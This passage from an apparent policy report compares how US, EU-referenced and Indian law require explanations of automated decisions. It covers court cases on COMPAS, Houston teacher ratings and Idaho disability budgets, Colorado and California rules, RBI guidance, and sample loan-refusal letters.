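- the developer keeps the method secret
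- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores overstate the risk for minority offenders
- nobody has yet tested the program on Wisconsin's population
- the program was meant for corrections staff, not for sentencing

These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt a score but don't show how much to discount it. The trial judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, which made the case easier to decide. But that was itself an after-the-fact explanation, and Loomis had no way to test it.

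The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. The state court's ruling therefore stands but binds only Wisconsin courts.

### Teacher ratings in Houston

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly with a program from the software company SAS. The program compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 fell into the lowest of five categories. In 2012 the district made low scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract. It also aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

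SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not check the scores it received. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher would get but still could not reproduce the scores. The district also warned teachers that it could not recalculate just one person's score. It would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

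The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss its procedural due process claim. He relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. The laboratory's samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. An appeals court held that a general description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for retesting. Smith concluded that teachers likewise needed a way to check their own scores.

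The district replied that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by making it reveal its secrets. Smith agreed but did not think this allowed the district to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not check. If secret algorithms made due process impossible, the right remedy was to overturn the district's policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

He dismissed the union's other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. In his view, governments may use "blunt tools" even if the results are only marginally useful. A crude formula could therefore be lawful if teachers were able to check it.

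The case was settled in October 2017 without a final judgment. The district had already stopped using the program, and it agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the teachers could not verify them.

Smith used "accurate" to mean that the program had calculated a score correctly, by its own method and from the right data. A neural network with published weights and data could pass this test and still be a black box.

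### Disability budgets in Idaho

In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities can receive care at home instead of in an institution through Medicaid, a public health programme. The state sets each person an annual budget. When it cut many of these budgets in 2011, it refused to disclose its formula and called the reasons "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the participants. A judge soon ordered the state to reveal the formula.

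The formula was about as simple as a scorecard. An assessor filled in a form about a person's needs, and software added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One woman's calculation for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. Anyone could have followed this arithmetic, so the budgets were opaque only because the state kept the formula secret.

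Examining the formula also showed that the state had built it badly. The state started with 3,512 people's records but could use only 733 because the rest had errors or gaps. One record listed a participant's budget as $24 million. The state's own staff estimated that the formula set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of participants. Earlier, when staff still reconsidered budgets by hand, they increased 62% of those they reconsidered.

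In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ruled that Idaho's budget formula was unreliable enough to violate due process. He told the state to improve the formula, test it regularly, and find someone to help each participant with an appeal, since almost 39% had no legal guardian. He had already rejected two versions of the budget notice because they did not explain why a budget had fallen, so Idaho had to give people reasons as well as a way to check the calculation.

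Part of the assessment came from a copyrighted booklet. Participants could look at it but could not copy the questions and answers or use it at an appeal hearing. The publisher feared losing sales and people preparing their answers in advance. Winmill applied the *Mathews* test and found that the risk of wrongly cutting someone's care outweighed these concerns. The state could protect the publisher by disclosing only the necessary pages and restricting their use.

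The two sides settled, and Idaho agreed to introduce a new method. It chose an assessment called SIS-A, whose publisher sold the user's manual on its website but would not let participants see it under any circumstances. In August 2023, in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that people appealing a cut might need the manual, and refused to let the state withhold it. The publisher stopped working with Idaho, so the state had to start again.

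On 31 March 2025, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Judge Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in contempt because it had missed a June 2022 deadline for the new method and still did not have one. He ordered it to pay the participants' lawyers for monitoring its progress for a year. The ACLU of Idaho reported in November 2025 that the state had yet to introduce a fair system.

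Due process limits how the state calculates a budget, but not how much care the budget buys. In 2026 Idaho's legislature cut the rates it pays some providers of disability care. Combined with the previous year's cuts, this lowered the rates by 10%, according to News From The States.

### How much secrecy due process allows

None of the three courts ruled that a trade secret prevents someone from contesting a decision, but they required different amounts of disclosure. Wisconsin's court let the method stay secret because the score was supposed to be only one factor among several. Houston's school district also argued that its teacher ratings were only one factor, but Smith didn't believe it, because the district had an official goal of removing teachers with low scores. In Idaho the software set the budget, and Winmill and Dale required the disclosure of whatever people needed to appeal.

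A government agency that wants to keep a system secret therefore has a reason to describe the score as one factor among many. Courts can test that description by comparing scores with outcomes, as they did in the EU's SCHUFA case. If almost everyone with a low score loses their job, the score is probably the deciding factor.

The Houston and Idaho rulings came from federal trial courts, so other judges do not have to follow them. The rulings let an agency choose between disclosing a vendor's method and no longer using it, but the agency can't force the vendor to cooperate. An agency would avoid Idaho's problem if its software contract stated what it may disclose.

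### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems and to assess these systems' effects every year. A company that used such a system to turn someone down also had to state the principal reasons, how the system had contributed and what kinds of data it had used.

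None of this took effect. The law was due to start in February 2026, but the state postponed it to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

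The new law covers software that uses personal data to help make important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance and health care. It applies if the software "materially influences" the decision, even if a person makes the final choice. According to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a company must tell people before it uses the software. If the outcome is unfavourable, the company has 30 days to describe the decision in plain language, explain the software's role and tell the person how to ask for more information. The person can also correct wrong data and request a "meaningful human review".

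Suppose an employer in Denver uses a program to rank job applicants and tells one of them that the program ranked her too low for an interview. This explains the decision and the program's role, but not that the program marked her down for a two-year gap in her employment. How much detail she can expect depends partly on rules clarifying the disclosures, which the state's attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

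The attorney general published draft rules in August and a revised draft in October. Businesses and consumer groups both objected. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least a year between the final rules and the date the duties begin. The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

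Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation before they face a penalty, unless the violation is deliberate or repeated. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay the law's start date, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was on hold.

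### California's right to learn the logic

California's rules are regulations under its general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. The state's privacy agency formally proposed them in November 2024, and they received final approval in September 2025. Early drafts covered software that played a key part in a person's decision, but the final version covers only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

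California's rules do not apply to a company if someone who knows how to interpret the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter's review could therefore exempt an employer there, whereas the employer in Denver would have to comply with Colorado's law even if a recruiter studied every application. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different.

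Where the California rules apply, a person can ask for the logic of the software. The answer must let them understand how the software used their data to produce its output, and how the company used that output in its decision. For the invented loan model, the company would have to explain how the missed payment and the debt led to a score of 40. A general description of how scoring works would not be enough. This is closer to the EU's right to an explanation than Colorado's description of the software's role is.

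The exceptions are wide. A company can leave out trade secrets and details that would help people commit fraud or defeat its security. Unlike the EU, California does not require the company to submit its secrets to an authority or a court, so the company itself first decides what to withhold. The privacy law also applies only to businesses that are large enough or trade heavily in personal data, and it largely exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law. Many people refused a loan will therefore still depend on the federal duty to give reasons.

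| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Materially influences a decision | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Explanation | The decision and the software's role | The logic applied to the person's data, and how the company used the output |
| When | Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision | On request |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Privacy agency and attorney general |
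| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

### Can Washington override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and called for a single national policy. The White House released a legislative proposal in March 2026. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however. Only Congress or a court can override one, and neither had done so by June 2026, according to the compliance company GLACIS. Colorado's own legislature replaced the state's 2024 law.

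The most detailed attempt in Congress was a 269-page draft bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published on 4 June 2026. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), it would block state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading AI companies twice a year. Colorado's duties on companies that use AI might survive such a law because they do not concern development. Colorado's requirement that developers document their software for customers would be more vulnerable.

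Supporters of a national rule argue that 50 different sets of requirements are expensive to follow, especially for start-ups. Colorado and California support this argument, since their rules differ enough that an employer in both states needs two procedures for the same hiring program. However, a national explanation rule would solve that problem as well as a ban on state rules. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats oppose the draft. EPIC has contested every federal attempt since the executive order and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

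In early December 2026, both states' rules were still due to start on 1 January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democratic gains in November's midterm elections to leave the differences between states in place for now, but thinks the gains could lead to a federal standard.

### In a state with neither law

Suppose a private employer in Ohio uses the same ranking program and rejects an applicant. Due process does not apply, because the employer is not part of the government. No general law requires the employer to tell her why she was rejected or what the program did. If the employer used a background report from an outside agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a copy and lets her dispute mistakes. If she had some reason to suspect discrimination, she could also sue and use the lawsuit to obtain documents about the program.

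Her rights depend on who made the decision and what it was about, and hardly at all on how opaque the software was. She would be better off if a bank in Ohio had refused her a loan, because federal law requires lenders in every state to give reasons for a refusal. She would also be better off if a state agency had cut her benefits, because she could demand notice and a hearing.

Other states' laws might help her. A national employer may find it easier to send everyone the notice that Colorado requires. Colorado's law may even apply to her directly, since CFO Dive reports that it protects people evaluated by "someone doing business in Colorado". A court might not read the law broadly enough to cover a job in Ohio. Even if it did, she could not sue under the law herself and would have to persuade Colorado's attorney general to take her case.

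## What do Indian law and regulators require?

India has no general law on AI and no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. As in the United States, the explanation a person can demand depends mostly on who made the decision. Public bodies must give reasons to the people their decisions affect, and banks must tell applicants why they refused them a loan. Private employers generally don't have to tell job applicants why they rejected them. The official documents that deal directly with opaque AI are mostly advisory. The newest is guidance on model risk that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, issued on 3 December 2026.

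### A summary of the data

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. Section 11 lets a person ask an organisation for a summary of the personal data it processes about her and what it does with that data, and ask who else has received it. Section 12 lets her have mistakes corrected, and section 13 lets her complain to the organisation and then to a new Data Protection Board.

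The Act has no counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, and gives no right to information about the logic of a decision. If the lender in the loan example were Indian, the refused applicant could learn that it held a record of her missed payment and used it to assess her credit, but she could not use the Act to learn that the missed payment and her high debt had together led to the refusal. In 2018 a government committee under the former judge B.N. Srikrishna considered a right to object to automated decisions, but preferred to make organisations check their own systems for discrimination.

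Section 8 comes closest to regulating decisions. An organisation that is likely to use personal data for a decision affecting someone must make sure the data are complete, accurate and consistent. This would help the applicant if the missed payment belonged to someone else with the same name, but not if the data were correct and the model gave them too much weight.

The rights to a summary and to correction apply only where a person consented to the processing or volunteered the data. A welfare department that takes data from another government database can rely on a different legal ground, and then neither right may apply. Under Section 17, according to TaxGuru, the central government can exempt state bodies, and can exempt any other class of organisation, including start-ups, for up to five years. The section also exempts processing to find out what a defaulting borrower owns.

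### The rule on algorithms

The government published detailed rules under the Act in November 2025. They place extra duties on "significant data fiduciaries", organisations the government singles out for the amount or sensitivity of the data they handle. According to the summary in Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*, these organisations must carry out yearly audits and impact assessments and ensure that their algorithms do not pose risks to users.

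The wording of *Rule 13* is narrower than that summary. It requires due diligence to verify that software is unlikely to put people's rights at risk when it hosts, displays, modifies, stores or shares personal data. The list doesn't include scoring people or making decisions about them, so a lender could argue that the rule covers only how its software handles data. More fundamentally, the Act gives people no right to an explanation, so a model can be completely opaque without putting any of their rights under the Act at risk.

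Most of these provisions are not yet in force. Under the *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), the parts that set up the Data Protection Board took effect on publication, but rule 13 and most other duties begin 18 months later, in May 2027. Taxmann's *India’s DPDP Act and Rules 2025* gives the same start date for the individual rights in the Act. The IT ministry has proposed a faster timetable, according to Khurana and Khurana's *Compression Of DPDP Enforcement Timeline Proposed By MeitY* (2026).

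### Public bodies and the duty to give reasons

Section 4 of the Right to Information Act of 2005 requires every public authority to give people the reasons for administrative decisions that affect them. The section does not exempt decisions that officials make with software.

The courts have developed a similar duty. In *S.N. Mukherjee v. Union of India* (1990), the Supreme Court held that officials who decide individual cases in a court-like way must generally record their reasons. Under an earlier ruling, *Mohinder Singh Gill v. Chief Election Commissioner* (1978), courts judge a challenged order by the reasons it contained, and officials cannot add new ones later.

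This could matter for after-the-fact explanations. Suppose an agency stops someone's pension because a program flagged her, and runs SHAP on the program only after she sues. She could argue that the agency is adding new reasons. The agency could reply that SHAP uncovers a reason the program had already used. It is unclear how a court would decide, but an agency could avoid the problem by working out the reason before sending the letter stopping the pension.

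### A ration card and someone else's car

The southern state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to check who qualifies for welfare. The eligibility rules are simple and public. For example, a family that owns a car does not qualify for subsidised food. The matching of records is opaque. The software compares details such as names and addresses across about 30 government databases to judge whether records with similar names belong to the same person.

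Bismillah Bee's family lost its subsidised food after Telangana's system wrongly identified her husband, a rickshaw puller, as a car owner with a similar name, according to an investigation by the Reporters' Collective that Al Jazeera published in January 2024. Between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected about 142,000 new applications without notice. These totals do not show how many of the decisions were due to the software.

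In 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cancelled cards. By July officials had reviewed 205,734 requests and found 15,471 of the applicants eligible, or about 7.5%. This is only a rough guide to the system's error rate, because many families may never have asked for a review and the circumstances of others may have changed since they lost their cards.

If officials had obeyed the duty to give reasons, they would have caught the mistake in Bee's case. A letter stating that her husband owned a car would have let her object at once. The letter would have reported the system's conclusion faithfully, even though that conclusion was false. The state could have prevented the mistake without explaining how the matching worked, by telling families what the software had concluded about them and hearing their answers before stopping their food.

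Explaining individual decisions would not have shown how often the matching failed. The state refused a request for the source code, saying its vendor, Posidex, owned the rights. The Right to Information Act exempts trade secrets unless a larger public interest justifies disclosure, so the result depends on how officials, and the commissioners who hear appeals, weigh that interest against trade secrecy. Error rates from a sample of checked cases would have been more useful than the code for judging the system, and much harder to call a trade secret.

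Outside checks of this kind have since become harder. The data protection law also amended the Right to Information Act, removing a clause that required officials to release personal information when a larger public interest justified it. The Hindu (2025) reported that the amendment, which campaigners had long resisted, took effect in November 2025, while the new privacy rights do not take effect until 2027. A researcher who wants to visit families that a system has removed from a welfare list may now find that officials refuse to release their names, although another clause still allows officials to disclose exempt information in the public interest.

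### Principles without a statute

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published seven principles for responsible AI in February 2021. Under the transparency principle, developers should record how a system is designed and how it works, and open it to outside scrutiny as far as possible. The principles created no legal duties and no enforcement body.

The IT ministry's India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary too. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, led the committee that drafted them. The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws could deal with most of the risks if Parliament amended them where necessary. It adopted seven principles from an RBI report published three months earlier. Ravindran had also served on the committee that wrote that report.

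One of the seven principles is "Understandable by Design". Under the ministry's version, a system should come with explanations and disclosures that help users and regulators understand how it works and what it means for them, as far as is technically feasible. That condition weakens the principle most for complex systems, where people most need explanations. A lender using a scorecard can always meet the principle, but one using a large neural network can argue that a full explanation isn't feasible. The EU's Court of Justice does not accept complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation.

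Later measures barely address explanations of AI decisions. In February 2026 the ministry changed its rules for online platforms to require labels on AI-generated images, audio and video, but these labels do not explain decisions. In December 2025 Bharti Pardhi, a member of the governing party, introduced a private member's bill on AI ethics and accountability, proposing an ethics committee and fines of up to ₹50 million. Parliament has not passed a private member's bill since 1970.

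### What lenders already have to do

Banks have had to explain refusals for much longer. Under the RBI's fair-practices rules, which date from 2003, a bank that rejects a loan application must tell the applicant in writing the main reasons that, in the bank's opinion, led to the rejection. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a neural network assessed the application. But the rules include nothing like the official US commentary on how to find the principal reasons behind a score. Because they require only the bank's opinion of the reasons, a bank may be able to give a plausible reason that doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision. The corresponding code for non-bank finance companies, which make many of the loans that Indians take out through phone apps, has traditionally not required reasons for a refusal.

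In *State Bank of India v. Rajesh Agarwal* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a bank must hear borrowers before it classifies their account as fraudulent, and must give reasons for its decision. The classification can shut a borrower out of bank credit for years. If software flags an account, the bank therefore has to state the allegation in a form the borrower can answer.

For loans made through apps, the RBI has also required lenders since 2022 to record facts such as a borrower's age, occupation and income, and to assess creditworthiness in an auditable way. In a report the RBI published in August 2025, a committee wrote that this rule "can be made to apply" to AI, so that credit assessments do not operate in a black box. The phrase suggests that the committee was not certain the rule already applied to AI.

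An assessment can be auditable without being understandable. If a lender stores each applicant's data, the model version and the score, an inspector can rerun any case and confirm the result, even if the model is a neural network that neither the lender nor the inspector can understand. The applicant has no right to request a rerun.

### The FREE-AI report

The RBI set up the committee in December 2024 to develop a framework for responsible and ethical AI in finance, called FREE-AI. The committee's eight members included academics, officials, a lawyer and executives from HDFC Bank and Microsoft. They produced 26 recommendations and seven principles, which they called sutras, after the Sanskrit word for thread.

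Under the sixth principle, the original "Understandable by Design", understandability is a core design feature and outcomes should be "understood by the entities deploying them". The principle is therefore aimed mainly at lenders. This is a sensible first step, since a lender that does not understand its model cannot explain a refusal. The IT ministry went further by adding users.

Customers appear mainly in the recommendations on disclosure and redress. The committee wanted lenders to tell customers whenever they are dealing with AI, let them switch to a person, and give them an effective way to complain about a decision made by AI. It called it "desirable" that customers should be able to challenge such decisions and ask for clarification. An annex suggests two changes to the RBI's existing rules:

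- Lenders would disclose to borrowers that they use AI to assess credit.
- Banks would set up a process for customers to contest decisions made by AI.

Neither change would oblige a lender to explain how its model reached a particular score. The public disclosures the committee recommended for annual reports and websites are also general, covering how a lender governs AI, where it uses AI and how many complaints it has handled. For high-risk uses such as credit, the committee wanted independent auditors to certify, among other things, that loan decisions are explainable, fair and consistent, but it did not say how they should test this.

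The committee also recommended some leniency. A lender would remain liable for any loss a customer suffered, but if it had followed the recommended precautions, supervisors would let it correct a first failure before considering penalties. Regulators would also relax compliance requirements for AI that brings new people into the financial system, for instance through loans of less than ₹100,000. Lenders using such AI would still have to be able to explain decisions well enough to show that they did not discriminate.

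### Who uses explanation tools

For the report, the RBI surveyed 612 of the institutions it supervises between February and May 2025. These institutions held close to 90% of the sector's assets. Only 127 of them, or 21%, were using or developing AI. None of the small urban co-operative banks were, compared with 27% of non-bank finance companies. Of the 583 AI applications reported, 13.7%, or about 80, were for credit underwriting.

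| Practice | Share of the 127 institutions |
|---|---|
| Retrain models periodically | 37% |
| Test for bias and fairness | 35% |
| Keep a person involved in decisions | 28% |
| Monitor whether data or model performance drifts | 21% |
| Keep audit logs | 18% |
| Use tools such as SHAP or LIME | 15% |

The last figure amounts to about 19 institutions. It is less alarming than it looks because most respondents relied on simple rule-based systems or moderately complex models, and a lender with a readable scorecard doesn't need SHAP. In interviews, they told the RBI that they preferred simpler models partly because these were easier to control and explain. The survey did not report how many of the institutions with complex models used explanation tools, which would be more informative.

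The figure for audit logs is harder to excuse, because even the simplest scorecard needs a record of its inputs and outputs so that someone can check a disputed refusal later. The bias tests also ran only during development, so they would miss a model that became unfair once real customers used it.

In a separate survey of 76 institutions and technology companies, 67% were exploring generative AI, mostly for internal use. They hesitated to use it with customers because of sensitive data, bias and the difficulty of explaining its output, even though no rule prohibited opacity. Most respondents (85%) wanted a regulatory framework.

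### The Reserve Bank's model-risk guidance

The RBI first proposed principles for models in August 2024, in *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*, a draft limited to lending. A much broader draft followed in June 2026, with comments open until 24 July. The final guidance applies to banks, non-bank finance companies and credit information companies, among others, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*. Under the guidance, lenders remain accountable for the results of models they buy and should validate those models independently. The risk committee of a lender's board should approve the lender's riskiest models, and people should be able to override AI systems or switch them off.

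EconoTimes does not mention explainability in its account. The June draft, RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), discussed it at some length, although the final wording may differ. It defined explainability as a model's ability to "express important factors influencing its results, in a way that is understandable". The FREE-AI report had used almost the same definition, taken from an international standard, but with the words "that humans can understand". The draft did not specify who has to understand the explanation, so a list of Shapley values that made sense only to the lender's data scientists might qualify.

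Under the draft, lenders would set their own thresholds for explainability. Each should make sure that its AI models are "explainable to the extent required for the business process", with higher thresholds for important decisions and for models that significantly affect customers. The draft gave no unit or minimum. One lender's threshold might be that its explanation method must give the same main factors for 95% of refused applicants whenever it repeats the calculation. Another lender's threshold might only require a written description of the model.

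The draft did not ban models that fall short. Where full explainability is not achievable, the lender should add other controls:

- more thorough and more frequent validation
- checks that corroborate the model's outputs before anyone relies on them
- continuous monitoring
- limits on how the lender uses the model

These controls can show that a model predicts well, and they may stop some bad decisions, but they do not explain why a particular applicant was refused. A bank that relied on them would still have to find the main reasons for the refusal to include in its letter to the applicant.

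Opacity also affects how closely a lender has to supervise a model. Under the draft, lenders would sort models into risk tiers by importance and complexity, and a model that is hard to explain would count as more complex. An Indian lender that replaced its scorecard with a model made of 500 decision trees might therefore have to move the model up a tier and get the board committee's approval, which gives it some reason to keep the scorecard. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a readable decision tree and a neural network fall into the same class if they do the same job. A simple model would still need scrutiny under the Indian draft if it were important, because lenders should not let low complexity offset high importance. Even a spreadsheet counts as a model if the lender uses it to set interest rates.

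The passages on vendors address the kind of secrecy that caused trouble in Telangana and Houston. A lender's contract with a vendor should give the lender enough technical documentation to understand and validate the model, and the right to audit it. If the vendor of an AI model still discloses too little, the lender should reduce the risk, for example by using the model less. A certificate from the vendor does not replace the lender's own tests.

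The draft's record-keeping provisions may help customers most. The draft calls for lenders to keep documentation that makes their AI models traceable, reproducible and auditable for at least ten years after they retire a model. A borrower who discovers an old mistake could then still ask a court or the RBI to find out how the model treated her.

### Does the guidance bind?

The draft was guidance "intended to assist" lenders. It used "should" throughout, and the RBI's binding Directions prevailed wherever the two conflicted. The final text is also a set of principles, so a lender does not break the law merely by setting a low threshold for explainability or none.

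Indian lenders may still take the RBI's draft guidance more seriously than the word "guidance" suggests. US bank supervisors promised in April 2026 not to criticise banks for departing from the supervisors' model-risk guidance, but the Indian draft contained no such promise. The RBI inspects the institutions the draft covers and can ask to see their thresholds. It has also left open further requirements for AI. In its *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, regarded the passages on AI as the most critical part of the draft.

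The draft offered customers little. Its consumer protection passage had only two sentences. The first told lenders not to use any model that harms consumers, which no credit model can literally satisfy, since they all reject some people who would have repaid. The second extended complaints procedures to models that customers deal with. Elsewhere, the draft called for a warning when customers are interacting with AI and a switch to human help on request. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) drew attention to the power to shut a model down at once. That power is useful when a model visibly goes wrong, but nobody would use it over one mistaken refusal.

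### Investment and medicine

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the stock market, has gone further than the RBI in writing binding rules. Since February 2025, its regulations have made any firm that uses AI solely responsible for the output, even if another company built the tool. Investment advisers must tell clients how far they use AI. In June 2025, SEBI consulted on broader guidelines, under which firms would document the logic of their models so that results are explainable and repeatable.

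SEBI's February 2025 rules on automated trading by small investors distinguish "white box" algorithms, whose logic the user knows and could reproduce, from "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user does not know. Anyone who offers a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm, and register it again if its logic changes. The definition depends on whether the logic is disclosed, so an instruction to buy whenever a share falls by 5% is a black box if the seller hides it. A published neural network might count as a white box even though nobody can follow it. The rules give the regulator records to inspect, but investors still do not see the logic of a black-box algorithm.

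In medicine, the main document is the Indian Council of Medical Research's 2023 ethical guidelines. They include explainability among the conditions for trusting AI in health care, and call for clinicians to keep control of decisions and for patients to know when AI is involved. Their influence comes mostly through the ethics committees that approve medical research, which can refuse a study if its developers cannot explain their model. The guidelines have much less influence on hospitals that buy finished products, and they do not explain how a doctor should check an individual AI recommendation.

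### Is the light approach enough?

The strongest argument for the light approach is access to credit. Millions of Indians have no credit history, so traditional scorecards can't assess them. The FREE-AI committee expected AI to help by using other signs of reliability, such as utility payments, mobile phone use and tax filings. According to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*, the RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, made the same case to bankers in August 2026, arguing that AI could approve people whom human lenders would have turned down. Strict explanation requirements might lead lenders to drop such models and go back to refusing these applicants.

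Supporters can also point out that most Indian lenders do not use AI yet. Small co-operative banks would struggle with anything like the EU's documentation duties, and detailed rules might be out of date before many lenders used AI. In the meantime, lenders remain responsible for what their models do. Malhotra told banks that they, not the algorithm, would be responsible for every decision, according to the Hindi-language report *RBI Governor on AI Adoption* (राज, 2026).

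Accountability of this kind depends on someone noticing the harm. Telangana was answerable for Samagra Vedika from the start, but it rechecked the cancelled cards only years later, after a lawsuit that went to the Supreme Court. New kinds of data make errors harder to notice. An applicant refused a loan for a missed payment can check whether she missed it, but if a model marks her down for how she uses her phone, she is unlikely to guess the reason and may not know the lender had the data. First-time borrowers with small loans, for whom the committee most wanted to relax compliance, are also the least likely to hire a lawyer.

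The argument from access is stronger against some rules than others. Documentation, outside audits and technical thresholds cost money, so a small lender could reasonably ask for lighter requirements. A letter giving the main reasons for a refusal is cheap by comparison, and Indian banks have had to send one for two decades. A lender can use phone records to approve more people and still tell those it refuses what counted against them. The weakest point in India's approach is therefore probably that non-bank lenders don't have to send such a letter, since their app-based loans are often the first formal credit a borrower applies for.

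## What must a lender tell the same refused applicant in each place?

The refused applicant in the loan example scored 40, and the lender required 60. Suppose a credit agency calculated the score, and the lender's software refused the loan without any employee looking at the application. The lender would have to tell her different things in the EU, the US and India. In the draft letters below, ordinary type shows what the law requires, and italics show good practice.

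### Three letters

A European lender must tell the applicant promptly that it has refused her, that it used automated processing and that she can ask for a person to reassess her. It owes her an explanation only if she requests one. In a country that has put the Consumer Credit Directive into national law, the reply could read:

> We refused your loan automatically because the score we bought from the agency was below our pass mark. A missed payment, high debts and a short credit history brought it below that mark, including an extra deduction for having both a missed payment and high debts. *We would have approved the loan without the missed payment or with lower debts, but a longer credit history alone would not have been enough.* You can ask one of our employees to review the decision and tell them why you disagree.

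The sentence in italics may also have legal value, because the Court of Justice suggested that a national court could accept such a statement as an explanation. The applicant can make the same request to the credit agency, since the lender relied entirely on its score. Górski quotes European guidelines that suggest she could also ask either firm, for example, why it considers a category of data relevant and what statistics it used to build her profile.

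An American lender must send its reasons, or an offer to supply them, without waiting for a request:

> We refused your loan mainly because of a missed payment, high debts and the length of your credit history. We used a score of 40 from the agency, which did not make this decision and cannot tell you the reasons for it, but will send you a free copy of your report if you ask within 60 days and will investigate anything you dispute. *We would have approved the loan without the missed payment or with lower debts.*

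A real notice also needs some standard details, such as the agency's address and the range of possible scores. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the statement that the agency did not make the decision. EU law would treat the same agency as having made an automated decision when it calculated the score. An American applicant who wants reasons therefore has to ask the lender, while a European applicant can ask both firms.

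An Indian bank could write:

> We cannot approve your loan, in our opinion mainly because of a missed payment and high debts. *Software made this decision using a score from the agency, and you can ask one of our employees to look at it again. We would have approved the loan with lower debts.*

Even if the lender is a non-bank finance company and gives no reasons, the applicant can still check for mistakes. India's Credit Information Companies (Regulation) Act of 2005 lets her ask the lender for a copy of the credit information it obtained about her, and ask for corrections. The copy would show the missed payment but not how much it lowered her score.

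| | EU | US | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does she get reasons? | When she asks | Within 30 days of a complete application, or on request if the lender only offers them | In writing from a bank; possibly never from another lender |
| Must the reasons match what the model did? | Yes | Yes | The bank's opinion may be enough |
| Must the lender say what would have changed the result? | No, but a court may accept this as the explanation | No | No |
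| Can she ask for a person to review the refusal? | Yes | No federal right | No general right |
| Whom else can she ask? | The credit agency, then the data protection authority | The credit agency, for her report | The credit agency, for her report; the RBI's ombudsman, if the bank does not resolve her complaint |

### What the letters leave out

Without the sentence in italics, the American letter gives the applicant three reasons but no way to tell which to act on. She could wait years for a longer credit history and be refused again, even though lower debts would have been enough for approval straight away.

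A counterfactual can leave out the largest factor. Suppose the European lender mentions only her debts, because they are the one thing she can change, and says it would have approved her if they were lower. The reply omits the missed payment, which accounts for 20 of the 40 points she lost, so she has no reason to check whether it was recorded correctly.

An Indian borrower who applies through a non-bank lender's app may receive neither reasons nor a counterfactual. Lack of space doesn't justify any of these omissions when the model is this small, since the European draft gives both reasons and a counterfactual in fewer than 100 words. Choosing what to tell the applicant is much harder when the model has 87 features.

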